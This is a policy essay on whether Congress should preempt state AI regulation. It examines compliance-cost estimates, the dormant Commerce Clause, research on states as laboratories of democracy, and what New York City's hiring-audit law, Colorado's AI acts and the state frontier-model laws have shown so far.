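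The link with past profits comes from data, but the figure of $98 billion to $112 billion is a projection. The index also doesn't measure whether laws agree or conflict, so fifty identical laws would score as high as fifty contradictory ones with the same number of restrictions. Castro and colleagues put Virginia's law in the same "high" category as California's, although the Chamber treats Virginia's as the consensus and California's as an outlier. Castro and colleagues don't subtract what companies would spend to comply with a federal privacy law, so the total is not what preemption would save.

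Castro and colleagues tested their model by using it to estimate what California's privacy law costs businesses in the state. They got $46 billion a year and found it reassuring that this was close to the $55 billion a year they attributed to Roland-Holst and colleagues. But the $55 billion is an initial cost, and the California Department of Finance (2019) likewise described each company's cost as one-time. Because one figure is annual and the other is one-time, their similarity does little to confirm the model.

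Roland-Holst and colleagues called the $55 billion figure "back of the envelope" and based it on a survey by TrustArc, which sells privacy-compliance services. The survey asked companies with more than 500 employees what they expected to spend. The economists assumed that the smallest firms would spend $50,000 each and the largest $2 million, and that three-quarters of California's businesses would have to comply. Nearly 99% of those businesses were smaller than any in the survey, so the economists described the result as an upper bound. The survey also offers some evidence on overlapping laws, since 83% of the companies already subject to Europe's data protection regulation expected to reuse some of their compliance work for California.

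California's later rules on automated decisions, such as whether to offer someone a loan or a job, are closer to AI regulation. The state's privacy agency commissioned *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which projected that the draft rules would have direct costs of $3.5 billion in the first year. Rinehart (2025) shows in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that only $835 million of that was for automated decisions, while cybersecurity audits accounted for $2 billion. Behnke, Chang and colleagues allowed 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time per company, a range that relied heavily on their own judgement.

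Rinehart suspects that officials underestimate such costs. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and two estimated that the first year's work on automated decisions would take 450 to 730 hours. He calls all these estimates "heroic". His ten-year total for the automated-decision rules, $18 billion to $28 billion, is harder to accept. He says it uses the state's numbers, but he quotes only $835 million for the first year and $125 million to $250 million for each later year, which add up to about $2 billion to $3 billion.

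In May 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that this cut the projected ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. California therefore halved the burden, by its own estimate, without any other state changing or repealing a law. The agency also projects $282 billion in benefits, almost sixty times the cost, but that estimate deserves at least as much suspicion as the cost estimate because it depends on how much cybercrime the rules prevent.

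Most AI-specific estimates come from business groups. Crenshaw and Richards started from a study by the Common Sense Institute, a pro-business research group, which projected that Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic bias would reduce the state's productivity by 1%. They entered a 1% fall for the whole country into REMI, a commercial model of the economy, and got losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. REMI calculates the effects of lower productivity, but it can't show that the law would lower productivity. The scenario also assumes that every state follows Colorado's rules, so it projects the effects of strict, uniform rules, and a federal copy of the law would produce the same losses. Colorado has since replaced the law, so probably nobody will be able to check the projection.

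CCIA claims that preemption would bring the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $39 billion of that would come from cheaper contractors. To get the other $561 billion, CCIA took a forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, attributed the whole gain to preemption, and calculated the extra tax revenue. This attribution is valid only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force.

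The App Association (2025), which represents app developers, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of a regulated AI system. That study examined the proposed EU AI Act, a single law for the whole Union, so it is weak evidence of what differing laws cost. The association told S&P Global that the full economic impact of a state patchwork "remains uncertain", which fits the evidence. None of these sources compares what the same companies spent before and after a second state passed a similar law, which would directly measure the cost of the differences.

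### The spillover argument

Supporters of preemption also argue, without relying on cost estimates, that one state's AI rules can affect people in other states. When Justice Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories in 1932, he said they could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". If a developer changes its model everywhere to satisfy California, the experiment is no longer confined to that state. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His example is California's rulemaking on automated decisions, which he says forces companies to re-engineer products they sell nationwide.

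Frazier worries mainly about democracy. Voters in Idaho have no say over legislators in Sacramento or Albany, yet they get AI models shaped by those legislators' rules. When the sponsor of New York's frontier AI bill said it would protect the whole country and the world, Frazier took this as a tacit admission that the state meant to regulate beyond its borders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is more worried that state rules could let China pull ahead. In Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics argues that a patchwork of state rules would be costly and still fail to protect consumers.

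Spillover makes a rule harder to learn from. If every company adopts California's rule nationwide, no state is left for comparison, and researchers can only compare outcomes before and after it took effect. A federal rule has the same defect, so spillover removes one advantage that states have over Congress but doesn't make federal rules any easier to learn from.

The harm to other states also depends on what the rule requires. If California requires a developer to publish its safety framework, people in Idaho can read the document too, and their chatbot works as before. But a rule that makes the model refuse certain requests changes what Idahoans can do with it. Chilson's comparison with fumes fits refusal rules much better than publication rules.

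Frazier would rather leave more of the experimenting to companies, partly through regulatory sandboxes, in which a government relaxes its rules for firms that agree to share information. He accepts that private governance tends to succeed only in competitive markets. Companies can test safety measures faster than a legislature can, but they may withhold embarrassing results unless they have a duty to share them.

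Domenic Powell, a fellow of the American Bar Association's administrative law section, defends state regulation in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*. He was answering the scholar Richard Pierce, who had warned of "a chaotic combination of inconsistent rules". Powell thinks the inconsistency is probably overstated because states coordinate. State bank supervisors share data and examine lenders jointly, attorneys general sue together, and the Uniform Law Commission drafts model laws for any state to adopt. This coordination reduces duplication and conflict, but it does nothing for the voter in Idaho, and AI regulators would have to set up their own arrangements.

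Powell also argues that Congress can learn from state laws what federal standards should be. He points to Senator Blackburn, who abandoned her compromise on the 2025 moratorium partly out of concern for the protections in Tennessee's ELVIS Act. In that case a state law did influence a federal decision, but through its popularity in Tennessee rather than through evidence about its effects.

### The pork decision

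Frazier believes the Constitution already forbids states from regulating beyond their borders. The argument relies mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws that interfere with interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from a startup lobby, lists three grounds for striking down a state law: it discriminates against outsiders, controls conduct in other states, or burdens interstate trade excessively.

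The Supreme Court considered the last two in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which is separate from the earlier case about California slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that they couldn't easily keep California's pork separate because different cuts of one pig end up in many states, and Frazier makes much the same point about training a model.

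The producers lost. All nine justices declined to adopt a general rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states. The majority added that companies selling in a state must normally obey its laws, and that Congress could set a national rule if it wanted one.

The justices disagreed about excessive burdens on interstate trade. The test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) has judges weigh that burden against a law's local benefits. Yale Journal on Regulation calls it the Court's major test for state laws that don't discriminate. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh the treatment of pigs against farmers' costs, while four would have let the producers try to prove their case. In a speech, Holyoak, then a federal trade commissioner, called the decision "fractured" but noted that most justices put discrimination at the core of the doctrine.

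A state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike would therefore probably survive, unless it imposed a heavy burden for little local benefit. Stout's International Center for Law & Economics regrets the decision as a retreat from policing state laws with effects elsewhere. President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws in court conflicts with how the doctrine has evolved, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*. Companies that object to California's influence will probably have to persuade Congress.

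### Vermont's food labels

In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food produced with genetic engineering, and food companies later persuaded Congress to preempt it. Connecticut and Maine had already passed similar laws, but those would take effect only if enough other states joined them. Vermont, with about 625,000 people, did not wait for other states and required the labels from 1 July 2016.

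A cereal maker could not cheaply print and distribute separate boxes for a market as small as Vermont. General Mills, Kellogg, Mars and several other companies announced they would label their products nationwide. Vermont's rule had spilled over into other states, which is what Chilson objects to.

The spillover also changed what Congress was willing to pass. In 2015 the House had voted to bar state labelling laws and leave labelling voluntary, but the Senate did not go along. With Vermont's deadline approaching, the two sides settled on a mandatory national label, which companies could provide as words, a symbol or a scannable code. Vermont had forced a decision by making delay expensive for the food industry. Its law had been in force for only four weeks when President Obama signed the bill on 29 July 2016, far too short a time for Congress to learn whether the labels helped shoppers.

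The new federal law preempted Vermont's immediately, but the Agriculture Department still had to write the national standard, and companies did not have to comply with it until January 2022. For more than five years, no law in the country required the labels, so the ceiling Congress had enacted worked as a moratorium.

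## Whether states really experiment and learn from each other

Justice Brandeis's remark about states as laboratories comes from his dissent in *New State Ice v. Liebmann* (1932), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state refuse a licence to a new ice company if existing ones already met demand. Judges and politicians have repeated the idea ever since. It depends on states trying new rules, someone observing the results, and other governments acting on them. Brandeis offered no evidence that these things happen, and he didn't need to, because he was arguing only that the Constitution left Oklahoma free to try. People who oppose preemption on the ground that it would reduce what the country learns do need that evidence.

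### Why a state might wait for others

Suppose that testing a new rule costs a state $6 million, counting enforcement and the risk of failure, and that the lesson is worth $4 million to each of ten states, including the one that runs the test. The test would be worth $40 million to the ten states together, but the state that ran it would lose $2 million. Each state would therefore rather let another go first, so nobody runs the test, a problem economists call free-riding.

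A reward can make the test worthwhile. If the state whose rule becomes the national one also receives a prize worth 3, its return rises to 7, which exceeds the cost of 6. The prize could be federal money, or just not having to rewrite its own law. But the state has to be fairly sure of winning it. A state with an even chance would value the prize at only 1.5, for an expected return of 5.5, which is still less than the cost.

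Federal funding has sometimes rewarded states that waited. Governing's *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms* cites health reform bills that offered states more than 90% of the cost of covering newly eligible poor families, compared with an average of 55% under the regular programme. States that had already chosen to cover those families could not claim the higher rate.

Free-riding matters less when a rule is worth having for its own sake. If the rule in the example gave its first adopter a benefit of 8, that state would adopt it without a prize, and the other nine would learn from it without trying it themselves. Much state legislation is probably like this, because legislators respond to problems that bother their own voters, and any lesson for other states is a by-product.

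### Choosing rules that neighbours won't copy

Free-riding can also distort which rules states try. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) showed this with a model of two states, each of which has an ideal rule, represented as a point on a line. Each state picks a rule, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve it. Once both have seen the results, each keeps its own rule or adopts its neighbour's.

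The working-paper version, Callander and Harstad (2013), illustrates this reasoning with a numerical example. An experiment has a one-in-three chance of success and costs a quarter of what success is worth. A state on its own would run it, because a third is more than a quarter. But suppose a neighbour is already testing a rule that suits both states equally well. A second experiment then helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has a two-in-nine chance, or about 22%. This is less than a quarter, so the state would rather wait and copy.

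The neighbour can prevent this by testing a rule the other state wouldn't want. Each state therefore moves its rule away from the other's preferences, even past its own ideal. The table shows the model's results for two states whose ideal rules are 0.3 apart. On this scale, a rule one unit from a state's ideal would cancel out the benefit of a success.

| | Distance between the rules tested | Expected net gain per state |
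|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for the two together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each state decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| One state's rule will later bind both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Ideally the states would test rules slightly closer together than their own preferences, so that either could use the other's success. Left to themselves, they test rules almost three times as far apart as their preferences. (States that differ a great deal have no need to do this, because neither wants to copy the other. If they are nearly identical, only one experiments.)

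In the last row, both states know that after the experiments a national majority will impose one of the two rules on everyone, choosing a successful one if it can. A state that has not experimented may end up under its neighbour's failed rule. Avoiding that loss gives each state a stronger reason to experiment, as the prize of 3 did in the earlier example, so neither has to make its rule as unattractive to keep the other from free-riding.

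Callander calls this a "sort-of tournament." In an interview with Andrews (2015) for Stanford's business school, he gives the Affordable Care Act as an example. President Obama and the Democrats in Congress adopted the main elements of a plan that Massachusetts had enacted under Governor Mitt Romney. Callander acknowledges that American states usually don't commit in advance to adopting the winning policy.

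In the model, harmonising has an advantage only under narrow conditions. With two states, each experiment's chance of success must be below one half. Otherwise both experiments will often succeed and one state will have to give up a rule that works, which makes success less valuable. The condition becomes stricter as the number of states grows. In an extension of the model, Callander and Harstad found that independent states always do better when the chance of success is at least one divided by the number of states. With fifty states, harmonising could help only if each experiment had less than a 2% chance of succeeding.

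A well-chosen prize also works better when states remain independent. If states that copy a successful rule pay the state that developed it, independent states can reach the best outcome in the table. Harmonisation can't, because it forces a single rule on states that want different ones. Harmonising after the experiments is better only if having the same rule is itself valuable enough to outweigh this. So with many states, the case for eventual uniformity depends heavily on how much uniformity saves, which existing cost estimates measure badly.

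The model also assumes that everyone can see whether an experiment succeeded, that success is equally likely in every state, and that the central government acts only after the results are known. The last assumption matters most for preemption. A federal law that barred state rules before any state had tried them would prevent the tournament, so the model supports preemption only after the results are known.

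### Would a national government experiment more?

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, compared independent regions with a central government that had to use the same policy everywhere. Each could choose between a policy with known results and an untested one. The central government considers what every region would gain from the lessons of an experiment, while a region acting alone ignores the gains to others. Strumpf found that the central government experiments more when the regions are similar enough that a policy that works in one will probably work in the others. The difference grows with the number of regions, because each region then has more neighbours to free-ride on.

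The result can reverse when there are several untested policies. A central government that can try only one at a time may try none, while two regions may each try a different one, because each learns more that way than by repeating its neighbour's experiment. This supports Brandeis, though he didn't argue that regions would choose different policies in order to learn from a neighbour's experiment without running it themselves.

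Strumpf showed that whether political ambition solves the free-rider problem depends on how voters judge politicians. Ambitious politicians experiment more if voters reward the most successful experiment, since being first with a good idea can then help a governor win higher office. But when voters reward whoever has the best results this year, politicians stay with the safe policy, because an untested one usually looks worse at the start.

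National governments can try different policies in different places. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in the United Kingdom over five years. The British government had tried financial incentives to stay in school in 15 areas and anti-smoking initiatives in 26. In their model of a country with three districts, a candidate for national office needs to win only two, and can impose risky experiments on the third so that voters in the other two benefit. Cai and Treisman conclude that national governments usually experiment too much for the good of the whole population, and independent districts too little. Adding more districts doesn't help much, because each becomes less likely to experiment and the expected total number of experiments levels off.

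Cai and Treisman deliberately leave out the possibility that local officials know local conditions better and so might choose better experiments. Their model and Strumpf's are also about how many experiments governments run, and both assume that a central government with authority over a subject is willing to use that authority to experiment. That assumption fails for a moratorium, so neither model gives a reason to expect a moratorium to produce more knowledge than the states would.

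### Who pays for the experiments, and who measures them

States pass far more new laws than a simple free-rider model predicts. In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, Tyler and Gerken (2021) attribute this to national networks of interest groups, activists and funders. These networks do most of the work needed to enact a new policy, and they give elected officials a political reason to support it. In the ten-state example, a foundation that drafts the bill and supplies the expert witnesses might reduce the state's cost from 6 to 3, which would make the test worthwhile for the state even without a prize.

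Tyler and Gerken call these political networks "the real laboratories of democracy today." They want courts to stop trying to protect state autonomy for its own sake and instead set ground rules for competition between the networks, including in preemption cases. On this account, a bar on state AI laws would mainly take away a place where networks can get their ideas enacted. They could still lobby Congress, but they would have one legislature to persuade instead of fifty.

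The networks do more to solve the problem of cost than to show which policies work. An advocacy group wants its policy to spread, so it has little reason to pay for a study that might show the policy doesn't work. Its opponents have the opposite bias. Anyone who wants an impartial answer may have to look elsewhere, and few states design their laws so that the effects are easy to measure.

In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen describe state policies as a "haphazard patchwork." A proper experiment starts with a hypothesis, controls for other things that might affect the outcome, collects data and repeats the test. States seldom coordinate enough to do this. Suppose one state requires AI developers to report incidents within 24 hours and another allows 72, but the two define an incident differently. If the first state receives more reports, nobody can tell whether the deadline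 or the definition caused the difference.

Wiseman and Owen found more rigorous experiments in federal programmes. After the dust storms of the 1930s, the Department of Agriculture built research stations in farming regions, tested ways of conserving soil and varied its methods from place to place. The work grew into a joint federal, state and local programme that has produced hundreds of scientific papers. They also cite federal wildfire management and Race to the Top, an education programme.

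Wiseman and Owen chose these cases to show what a federal government can do, so the cases don't show how often it does it. They say that no level of government is always the better experimenter, and they warn that federal intervention in some fields threatens important state and local experiments. Their evidence does weaken the assumption that experiments have to come from the states. It also suggests that a federal agency could make an inexpensive improvement by helping states collect comparable data while leaving the rules to them.

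### When states copy what works

Some copying involves no learning. Strumpf retells how ten other states adopted a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. States that copy more carefully may still be responding to something other than a policy's results. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), states adopted lotteries because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. Lawmakers may also copy a policy because it helped politicians elsewhere, whether or not it achieved its purpose.

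*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) provides the clearest evidence that a policy's results influence whether other states copy it. It examined changes to state children's health insurance programmes from 1998 to 2001. Earlier studies usually followed each state until it adopted a policy. Volden instead compared pairs of states in each year, to see whose policy a state moved towards and whether that policy had been working. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) later set out this design as a guide for other researchers.

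States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs, and it mattered more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did. The difference between legislatures and agencies is a little surprising, since agencies have the specialists.

Children's health insurance was close to an ideal case for learning, because the states were spending federal money on the same goal at the same time and could count how many children had insurance. Few regulations have results that are so easy to compare. The results of a rule meant to prevent a rare disaster are especially hard to compare, because a state where nothing has gone wrong may have a good rule or may just have been lucky.

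### Smoking rules, from cities to states

Cities can serve as laboratories for their states in the same way. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) studied three kinds of smoking rule in all fifty states between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. It recorded whether each state without a given rule adopted it each year, which gave 2,256 observations, and tested whether adoption was more likely when a larger share of the state's population lived in cities that already had such a rule.

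Across all states, local rules made no clear difference to whether the state passed its own law. Shipan and Volden thought two opposing effects might be cancelling each other out. In a "snowball effect", a local rule shows that the idea is workable and popular, and the state adopts it. In New York, for example, policymakers were reassured that restaurants had survived local smoking limits. In a "pressure valve effect", campaigners who have won in their own cities stop pushing for a state law.

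Shipan and Volden found that the balance between the two depended on how professional a state's legislature was, meaning how well its members were paid, how well staffed it was, and how long it sat. The table gives their estimates for restaurant rules, using legislators' pay as the measure of professionalism.

| Legislators' annual pay | Yearly chance of a state rule when no cities have one | Yearly chance when city rules cover half the population |
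|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Almost zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

On a broader index of professionalism, the pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states. Local limits on cigarette sales made a state law more likely where health groups were among the most influential lobbies, and less likely where those groups were weak. So local experiments influenced state policy mainly where legislators had the time and staff to study them or where an organised group brought the results to their attention.

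Neighbouring states had a more consistent influence. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a smoking rule raised the state's odds of adopting the same rule in a given year by 59%. Shipan and Volden could not tell whether legislators were learning from their neighbours or had stopped worrying about losing restaurant customers across the border.

Too few states passed smoking laws that preempted local ones for Shipan and Volden to work out what led states to adopt them, and the main results were the same with or without those states. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008), which studies the 675 largest American cities over the same period, treats coercion by state governments as one of the forces that shape local policy. A city that is barred from passing a smoking rule can't set an example for its state or for other cities. Judging by the earlier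 results, this loss would be greatest in states with professional legislatures, where local rules tend to spread to the state level. In other states, local rules made state action less likely, so preemption would leave residents with less protection but deprive the legislature of few lessons it would have used.

Congress can also affect state experiments without preempting anything. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarises later work by McCann, Shipan and Volden, which found that national debate about a health policy made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own reforms. Legislators there may have hoped that Congress would deal with the issue for them. A preemption bill that spends years in committee could discourage some state laws in the same way, even if it never passes.

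### The growing role of party

The smoking and health insurance studies cover the years up to about 2000, and the way policies spread has changed since then. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected the adoption dates of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects including education, health, crime and guns. For every state that had not yet adopted a policy, they measured whether similar states had been unusually quick or slow to adopt it. They defined similarity by geography, by population and economy, by how residents voted for president, and by which party controlled the state government.

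The table converts some of their estimates into odds. Each figure is the increase in a state's odds of adopting a policy in a given year when similar states have been about as quick to adopt as possible, compared with when they have been neither quick nor slow.

| States that had already adopted the policy | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 43% | 52% |
| States with a similar presidential vote | 11% | 62% |
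| States under the same party's full control | No consistent effect | 90% |

Geography matters about as much as before, but party now matters more. Voters' opinions don't explain the change. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for how similar voters' policy views were, the estimate for party control barely moved.

These figures show a pattern but not its cause. For stronger evidence, DellaVigna and Kim looked at states where one party had just gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers. Since 1990, such a change has raised the yearly chance of adopting a policy that suits the new governing party by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 5%. It made no difference to nonpartisan policies. Before 1990, a change in control had no detectable effect even on partisan policies.

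Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, shows how partisanship can limit learning between states. When states first decided whether to join in the 1960s, their politics did not predict how soon they joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered states an expansion of the programme, and the federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit and could easily have drawn on any lessons from the early adopters, yet they adopted the expansion later or not at all.

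DellaVigna and Kim don't know how well most of the 602 policies worked. Among some that economists had already evaluated, party had become a strong influence on the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. So a good result in one state doesn't stop partisanship from affecting where a policy spreads, though it may still persuade legislators in states that the same party controls. Policies have also been spreading faster since 2000. A larger share now reaches between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that reaches more than 20 has not grown.

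DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how a new policy from California would spread. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. This partisan split makes a policy's results less likely to influence other states' decisions and also harder to interpret. If only Democratic states adopt a rule, researchers can compare them with Republican states, but the two groups differ in many other policies, any of which could explain a difference in outcomes.

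## What state and city AI rules have taught so far

Most state and local AI rules are too new to study the way political scientists studied smoking rules over 25 years. New York City's law on hiring software, in force since July 2023, has received the closest scrutiny. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, and California's has applied since early 2026.

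### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score, rank or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law doesn't forbid biased software. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with poor results, which would lead employers to look for fairer tools.

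The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked whether an applicant could find the audits. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rates were little better among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

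Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this is mass disobedience. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring résumés. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions, and the other gives the score 40% and an interview 60%. Only the first bank needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit may mean either that the employer broke the law or that it had nothing to audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

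Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer under federal discrimination law. An employer that publishes nothing risks a city fine of at most $547,500 a year, and the city relies on complaints to find violations. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. This gap is what one would expect if employers hid bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

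The law made these problems worse by putting its duties on employers, although outside vendors usually build the software and hold much of the data an auditor needs. The city also keeps no central collection of audits, so the students had to search page footers and FAQs for them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every published audit they could find, 116 by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a single audit can report dozens of ratios.

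The ratios are also less reliable than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. If it advanced all 20 women, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure dropped to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

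Employers without enough real data may use test data instead. Some auditors created this data by giving imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, which can't show how the software treats real people.

The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the first two years of enforcement. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's help line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

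The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the software. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The law led to that change, but nobody measured whether the people who took over the screening were fairer than the tools.

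Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it to discriminate. New York's Local Law 144 has no such ban, though it is unclear whether New York's troubles influenced Illinois's decision to include one.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, medical care and other important services. It would have required developers and deployers (the businesses and agencies that use the systems) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked for revisions before it took effect.

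A few weeks later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a public letter to revise the act. Although their state had been the first to legislate, they said they were open to delaying the act so that it would be consistent with the rules they expected other states to pass (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024).

Legislators couldn't agree on changes in 2025, so they moved the start date from February to June 2026. Polis then appointed a working group from business, labour and consumer organisations, which agreed on a replacement in March 2026. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the bill, SB 189, passed the legislature in less than two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. By then xAI had sued, and Weiser had agreed not to enforce the original act for the time being.

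The table compares the two laws, using Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) and Woodruff's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

| | 2024 act | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk assessments | Required | Not required |
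| Notices to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Public disclosure | Details of how AI affects decisions and what data it uses | Notice that a tool is in use |
| After a decision against someone | An appeal where feasible | An explanation within 30 days, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026; never took effect | January 2027 |

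Under SB 189, Colorado will have less information about AI systems. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years, but they won't have to assess their systems' risks or notify the attorney general about them. Colorado dropped the assessment and notification requirements without any act of Congress.

Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the change on lobbying. He told a Senate committee about the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending on AI policy, and complained that the new bill had "no testing, no requirements". The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had suggested the working group, which held some closed meetings, and SB 189 closely followed the group's draft. Rodriguez also blamed the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation. Federal opposition can't be the whole explanation, because California, Texas and Utah went ahead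 with their own rules, as Woodruff points out.

Lobbying can't be the whole explanation either. According to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, Weiser, whose office would have enforced the 2024 act, was among those who called its rules unworkable. A coalition of labour and consumer groups welcomed SB 189 as "a good first step".

The drafting also improved in at least one respect. SB 189 applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This wording would probably cover both banks in the résumé example, so it closes much of the gap that makes New York's law so hard to study. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* mentions that the working group looked at national policy trends, but it is unclear whether the group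 took this lesson from New York.

Colorado's politicians probably learned something about which duties businesses would accept and which words were too vague to enforce. They could not have learned whether the 2024 act reduced discrimination, because no company ever had to comply with it. If a state is learning from an experiment, its decisions should depend on the results, and Colorado had no results to use. In 2024 Grace Gedye, a policy analyst quoted in Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, said that the act's "real measure" would come "years down the road".

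The state is now writing detailed rules for SB 189, again without much evidence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) credits the attorney general's office with constructive changes after earlier comments. But he points out that it has published no estimate of compliance costs, and he asks that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The Chamber also wants to narrow a presumption about when software materially influences a decision. If the state narrows it too far, companies could regain some of the discretion that New York's employers have.

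### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework explaining what level of catastrophic risk they consider unacceptable, how they reduce such risks, and how they protect their models' weights, the learned numbers someone could use to run a stolen copy. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, which may begin long before the public has access. Developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.

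The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the three laws share most of their transparency provisions, but that New York and Illinois each went further than California.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership and business filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
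| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million, if repeated | $3 million, if repeated |

New York also gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers and require developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

Illinois's legislature added audit requirements when California's law had been in force for less than six months. Legislators may have been right that published promises need checking, but they had little time to see whether companies kept them, so the requirements were reasonable guesses about where a disclosure law would fail.

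### How California's text reached Congress

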